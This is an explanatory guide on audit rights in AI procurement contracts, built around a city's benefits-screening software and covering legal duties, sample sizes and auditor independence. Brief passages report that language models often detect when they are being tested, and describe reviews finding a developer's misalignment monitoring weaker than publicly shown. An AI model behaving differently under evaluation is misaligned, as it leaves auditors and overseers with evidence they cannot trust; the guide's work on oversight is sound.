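In the Houston teachers' case, the city's public school district accepted such secrecy from a private company, SAS. The district rated teachers partly on scores that SAS calculated from pupils' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept its algorithms and software secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not verify the scores or hire anyone else to do so.

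In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The teachers' expert had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, but could not reproduce the scores. The judge thought that if a secret algorithm made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy, not to make the software vendor, SAS, give up its secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

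The vendor kept its secret, but the customer could no longer use what it had bought. If a vendor refuses all access, a public buyer can argue that a product whose decisions no one can check may be unusable for the purpose it was sold for.

Vendors do have something to protect. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes, each stronger form of access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Three compromises reduce that risk:

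- **Inspection on the vendor's premises.** The auditor reads code or training records on the vendor's machines and takes no copies. This suits documents and code, but the auditor must be able to run the system as well as read about it. The Houston expert's failure to reproduce the scores is a good reason to write that into the contract.
- **A neutral auditor under confidentiality.** The auditor sees the secrets and gives the buyer only conclusions and supporting evidence. The confidentiality agreement should protect the method without covering the findings, or the buyer may be unable to act on them. Pinsent Masons add that a financial regulator will not sign such an agreement, so a bank should not promise that it will.
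- **Query access without copies.** The auditor tests the model through an interface and never holds its weights. Vendors should find this easiest to accept, since customers already use the product this way. An interface can also return log-probabilities or run selected white-box tests on the vendor's servers.

All three mainly reassure the buyer. They may do little for a rejected applicant, who, like the Houston teachers, needs enough information to challenge a particular decision. The EU clauses include an optional duty to explain individual decisions. This duty extends to source code and data sets, and it lets the buyer give affected people the information they need. Australia's template for bespoke systems has a similar duty. A public buyer should include one of these duties even if a neutral auditor handles the rest.

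### What standard terms and the law already provide

Morgan Lewis's *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation* (2025) reports that "some" agreements include audit rights or compliance certifications, which suggests that many do not. The Brennan Center found that few vendors give US agencies the information needed for meaningful tests, audits or impact assessments.

The large vendors' standard business terms contain audit rights, mostly in the addenda that govern personal data. Microsoft's addendum directs customers first to independent auditors' reports. If those do not satisfy a customer's legal requirements, the customer and Microsoft agree on the scope, timing and fees of a further audit. Google Cloud's addendum lets a customer covered by European data protection law carry out an audit or appoint an independent auditor, but Google may charge for the audit and may object to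 an auditor that competes with it. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer business customers data processing addenda.

These rights concern how the vendor handles the customer's data and do not entitle an ordinary customer to inspect the weights or training data of a hosted model. Customers get black-box access by using the service, but vendors' terms commonly forbid reverse engineering and attempts to bypass safeguards. An auditor who plans hostile tests should therefore get written permission. Vendors revise their terms online, so a buyer should keep a copy of the version it accepted.

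EU law requires some of this access. Under Article 28(3)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a supplier that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must provide all information necessary to show that it meets its duties under that article. It must also allow audits and inspections by the customer or the customer's auditor. The supplier must impose the same data protection obligations on any subcontractor that processes the data. A city could use this right to check who can read applicants' files and whether the vendor deletes them, but not whether the software assesses applicants correctly.

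Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include software for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The provider of the finished system and any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This duty does not override trade secrets, and it gives the final customer no audit right of its own.

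Article 25(4) applies to benefits screening from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products covered by their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, a buyer that wants the finished system's provider to have such an agreement has to ask for one.

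Buyers have the most leverage before they choose a supplier. Mistakes in the contract can last, because some government AI contracts run for a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

### An example: software that screens benefit claims

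Suppose an EU city buys its screening software from an integrator, a company that builds a product from other companies' parts. The integrator rents a language model that runs on its developer's servers. The integrator wrote the model's instructions, the eligibility rules and the interface that caseworkers use.

The integrator can by itself let the city test the whole product, read its instructions and rules, obtain its logs and test results, interview the integrator's staff and visit its offices. It can also name the model it uses and promise not to switch without approval. Australia's template includes such a term, under which the buyer approves the underlying model and may terminate the contract if it rejects a proposed replacement.

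The integrator cannot promise access to the developer's data and processes because, as Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* points out, main contractors typically cannot see them either. The city therefore needs flow-down terms for training records, the developer's internal test results, interviews with its staff, any inspection of the weights, advance notice of model updates and continued access to the old version. The integrator may also need the developer's permission to let an outside auditor query the model directly. The auditor will want to do this because comparing the bare model's answers with the finished product's can show whether a fault lies in the model or in the integrator's rules.

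If the developer refuses everything beyond its standard terms, the city can still run black-box tests on the finished product and use the integrator's records, the developer's published documents and the city's GDPR rights over applicants' data. It can find out, for example, that the software wrongly rejects applicants with irregular incomes and make the integrator correct the results, but it may never learn whether the training data is the cause.

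Whether that is enough depends on the use. If the software only sorts files for caseworkers who read every one, the city could reasonably accept it. If it rejects claims automatically, the city should probably insist on more or choose another product. Pinsent Masons' solution for banks also works here. The contract gives the supplier a fixed period to obtain the missing rights, and if the supplier fails, the customer can require a different subcontractor or leave without penalty. Alternatively, the integrator could use a model whose weights anyone can download. It could then give an auditor white-box access without the developer's consent, but could not provide the training data.

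In plain words, the city's clause could provide the following. The periods are illustrations that the parties can change.

1. The city, its appointed auditor and any authority that supervises the city may check whether the software and the supplier comply with the contract, including its targets for accuracy and fairness.
2. They may test the version that caseworkers use at any time, with cases the supplier has not seen. The supplier provides test access and does not keep the cases or train on them.
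3. Within ten business days of a request, the supplier hands over its logs, instructions to the model, eligibility rules, test results and whatever it holds about the training data. It keeps these records until seven years after final payment.
4. The city may carry out one planned audit a year, with 20 business days' notice, including visits and staff interviews.
5. A serious incident, a failed test or a change to the model or rules entitles the city to an extra audit on two business days' notice.
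6. The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new model version and keeps the old one running until the city has tested and accepted the replacement.
7. The supplier may require the auditor to inspect trade secrets on its premises or under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor may still rerun decisions and report all findings to the city, which may publish the conclusions and explain individual decisions to applicants.
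8. The supplier obtains matching rights from the model's developer within 90 days. If it cannot, the city may require another model or end the contract without penalty.
9. The city pays its auditor and the supplier's reasonable costs. If the audit finds a material breach, the supplier bears both.
10. The supplier fixes any breach by a reasonable deadline that the city sets. The city may suspend use in the meantime and terminate if the supplier misses the deadline.

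The sixth item depends on the developer, because an integrator cannot keep a hosted model running after its owner withdraws it. If the developer won't commit to a period, the fallback is a right to suspend the software, without paying for it, until the city has tested the new version. If the city has to give something up, it would do better to concede visits to the supplier's offices than testing, records or the right to leave. A visit would add little to what the city can learn about wrongful rejections from its own tests and the supplier's logs.

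## Carrying out the audit and how it can fail

Suppose the city in the example has signed its contract, and applicants with irregular incomes complain that the software has wrongly rejected them. To investigate, the city has to decide what question to answer, choose an auditor, settle which version of the software to test, run the test, examine the supplier's records, report the findings and enforce the contract. A mistake at an early step may go unnoticed until the supplier disputes the final report.

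### Setting the question

An auditor can't measure whether software is "fair" or "reliable" until someone defines the error that matters, such as wrongly rejecting more than 2% of eligible claimants. The definition needs to specify "of eligible claimants" because the same results can produce very different percentages. If 10,000 people apply and 8,000 qualify, the software might reject 160 of those 8,000 along with all 2,000 who don't qualify. It has wrongly rejected 2% of eligible claimants, but 7.4% of its rejections are wrong, and 98.4% of all its decisions are correct. The contract and the audit need to use the same measure, or the supplier can respond to a bad result by citing a different measure that looks better.

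Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. The essay is about humanity losing control of AI, but a buyer has a similar problem if its contract promises only "appropriate" accuracy. If the audit report describes the supplier's procedures at length but never gives an error rate, the audit question was probably too vague.

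### Choosing an auditor

The auditor should be independent of the supplier, which is harder to arrange when the customers own the supplier. *DORA 252*, an answer from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, to a question submitted in July 2025, deals with such a case. Several financial firms that were the sole owners of their technology provider wanted one outside auditor to examine it for all of them, with the provider's general meeting approving the choice. The firms might prefer a clean report because they own the provider, even though as customers they would want the auditor to find faults.

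EIOPA allowed joint decisions of this kind, provided that each firm's management remains responsible for approving the auditor and the audit's scope, frequency and method, and that each firm keeps the right to carry out its own audit. The auditor must also have "appropriate independence", which EIOPA did not define.

Social ties can affect an auditor's independence, as can money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the AI developer Anthropic several times in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job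 offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. METR's disclosures at least let readers judge the conflict for themselves, and a buyer should ask its own auditor for similar disclosures.

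An independent auditor is little use without skill. One who lets the supplier choose the test cases, or who can't explain how the sample was drawn, probably lacks it. Buying a certificate instead still requires skill. Out-Law's *Audit rights in outsourcing* points out that a bank's staff need relevant expertise to review certificates too. A city without a statistician could hire one to design the test and have its own caseworkers decide the correct answers.

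### Fixing the version under test

The results can change if the model, the integrator's instructions, the eligibility rules or the settings change. The auditor should therefore record the version of each, and the supplier should either freeze them all during the test or log every change.

The auditor can detect an unannounced change to the product by running the same 50 cases on the first and last days of the test. Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so the auditor should run the cases several times on the first day to measure how much the answers normally vary. A much larger difference on the last day suggests that the product has changed, in which case the auditor can't combine the results into one error rate.

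The city should also test through the same login that caseworkers use. It needs no special visit for this and usually no notice.

### Running the test

The city draws past claims at random from everyone who was eligible, including people the software rejected. Experienced caseworkers confirm the right answer for each claim without seeing what the software decided. The auditor then runs the claims through the software and counts the wrongful rejections.

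If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all come out right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants enough cases for that chance to fall to 5%, which takes roughly 3/*p* cases. Put the other way round, if *n* independent, representative cases produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. One error raises the number of cases needed by more than half:

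| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

The city has to choose its column before it starts. If it plans 149 cases, finds an error and then carries on to 236, it gives the software a second chance to pass, and the risk of accepting a bad product rises above 5%.

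Repeating 50 cases three times does not produce 150 independent cases. A test that finds no errors overall can also miss a problem in a small group. If only 30 of 299 claimants have irregular incomes, the error rate among them could still be about 10% even if the test finds no errors. Since the complaints came from that group, the city should draw a separate sample of at least 149 eligible claimants with irregular incomes.

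Random testing will usually miss rare, serious faults. A 299-case test has a 97% chance of missing a fault that affects one claim in 10,000, but a city that handles 200,000 claims a year would see about 20 instances of it. A caseworker who needs ten minutes to work out the correct answer to each case would take about 25 hours for 149 cases, but 5,000 hours, or nearly three years, for the 30,000 cases needed to rule out the rare fault. It makes more sense to look for such faults directly, by writing unusual cases designed to trigger them and by reading appeals, complaints and logs. This can reveal that a fault exists, but not how common it is, because the cases are no longer representative.

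Model updates raise a different problem, since the city now wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed for each version is roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 reflects a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power), both conventional choices. Telling a 3% error rate from a 5% rate takes about 1,500 cases for each version. Running the same cases through both versions can reduce this number, because only the cases on which they disagree help distinguish their error rates. In the best case, where the new version repeats every old error and makes some new ones, about 400 cases are enough.

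A city can't prepare 1,500 cases from scratch in the 30 days its contract allows for each new version, unless it has several caseworkers to spare. It needs to prepare a bank of cases in advance and regularly add new ones, in case the supplier learns the old ones. If the supplier updates the model every month, the city faces a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if no update changes the error rate. It should therefore repeat the test with new cases before acting on a narrow result. The city should also compare each new version with the results of the one it first accepted, because comparing it only with the previous version can miss a slow decline.

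Models often detect that they are being tested, which makes the results weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the company's own assessment.

### Examining the records

Records can explain an error the test found and show whether the supplier already knew about it. The auditor should ask for the underlying data as well as the supplier's summary, then pick some decisions from the city's files and check that the supplier's logs contain them. Problems usually show up as gaps in the logs or totals that don't match the data.

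METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can learn from internal material. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk of a model automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but it relied partly on other evidence because it thought Anthropic's was inadequate.

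In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the company was less sure and called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

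Anthropic gave METR access by choice, not under a customer's audit right, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can take that access away. Bot Mutiny reports that during the November assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. A supplier that did this to the city could be in breach of contract if the clause covered the relevant records.

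Some suppliers will offer a certificate in place of records. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used security standard, may be good evidence of how the supplier protects applicants' files, but it does not measure wrongful rejections. The auditor should check which systems the certificate covers and when the certifier examined them. In the presentation *Latest Developments on Governance and Outsourcing*, EBA official Rummel (2019) interprets the ban on relying solely on certificates to mean that a bank must eventually do its own audit or appoint its own external auditor. Out-Law reports that banks and suppliers often compromise by listing the circumstances that entitle the bank to an individual audit. This can work if the list includes a failed test, but a list limited to security breaches would not help the city.

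### Reporting the findings

A useful report states the question the audit addressed, the software version tested, how the auditor chose the cases, the number of cases and errors, and the resulting range for the error rate. It also lists anything the supplier refused to show. A summary such as "The software performed well in testing" leaves out whether the auditor tested 20 cases or 20,000.

The supplier may want to remove confidential material before publication. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence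 that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

That reason is plausible, but readers still cannot check the central conclusion. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and include a table of important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much depends on METR's judgement. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, a pressure that an auditor with contractual rights should feel less.

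A right to redact doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The city should receive the full findings, and its contract should follow the same practice for any public version by requiring the auditor to state what is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

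### Enforcing the contract

If the software fails, the city sends the supplier the findings, sets a deadline for a fix and, if the errors are serious, suspends the software as its contract allows. It should then test the corrected version with cases the supplier has never seen, because a supplier that has received the failed cases can fix those alone. If the product passes the old cases but fails new ones, the supplier has probably done this. The city also has to find the people the software already rejected, which it can do by rerunning old claims from the logs.

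Enforcement often fails because the buyer can't manage without the supplier. The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing register* (2024) counted 10,427 contracts with outside suppliers for critical functions at 109 large banks. The banks said they could not bring 2,042 of these functions back in-house and could not replace the supplier for 529. A threat to leave means little in such cases. Repeated extensions of the deadline suggest that the buyer has no alternative, so the city should make sure caseworkers can still process claims by hand.

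### How often customers use audit rights

The same ECB analysis gives some of the best figures on whether banks audit their suppliers, but only for some contracts. Banks had 29,022 contracts for critical functions, including contracts with companies in their own group. They reported that 3,507 of these did not comply with the EBA's guidelines, and they had not audited 2,123 of those, or about 61%, in the previous three years. The ECB published no audit count for the other 25,515, so we can't tell from these figures how often banks audit critical suppliers in general. Banks may well have audited the non-compliant contracts less often than the others. But the banks assessed their own compliance, and the ECB warned that the true number of non-compliant contracts could be higher.

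There appears to be no comparable public count for US federal purchases of AI. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reported in June 2023 that the Defense Department lacked department-wide guidance on buying AI. That finding concerns how officials prepare a purchase, not whether they later inspect the product.

Pooled audits are better documented. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, an association of European financial firms, had 39 members when it audited Google Cloud remotely in 2020. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its fifth annual audit by the group in January 2024 and another in July 2025. A separate audit of AWS for German insurers, announced in March 2026, had 36 participants that together held over 63% of the German market by premiums. These announcements come from the suppliers, so they are good evidence that the audits took place but not of what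 the auditors found.

Joint audits still take time and staff. A group for London banks began developing its scheme in 2019 and announced its first completed audit in January 2025, according to WCIT (2025), the City of London technologists' association that helped organise it. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group requires every participating firm to nominate at least one auditor and one legal contact, and does not hire an outside firm to do the work for the whole group. Members may bring in their own outside auditors but must direct them, so a small bank with no audit staff to spare would struggle to take part.
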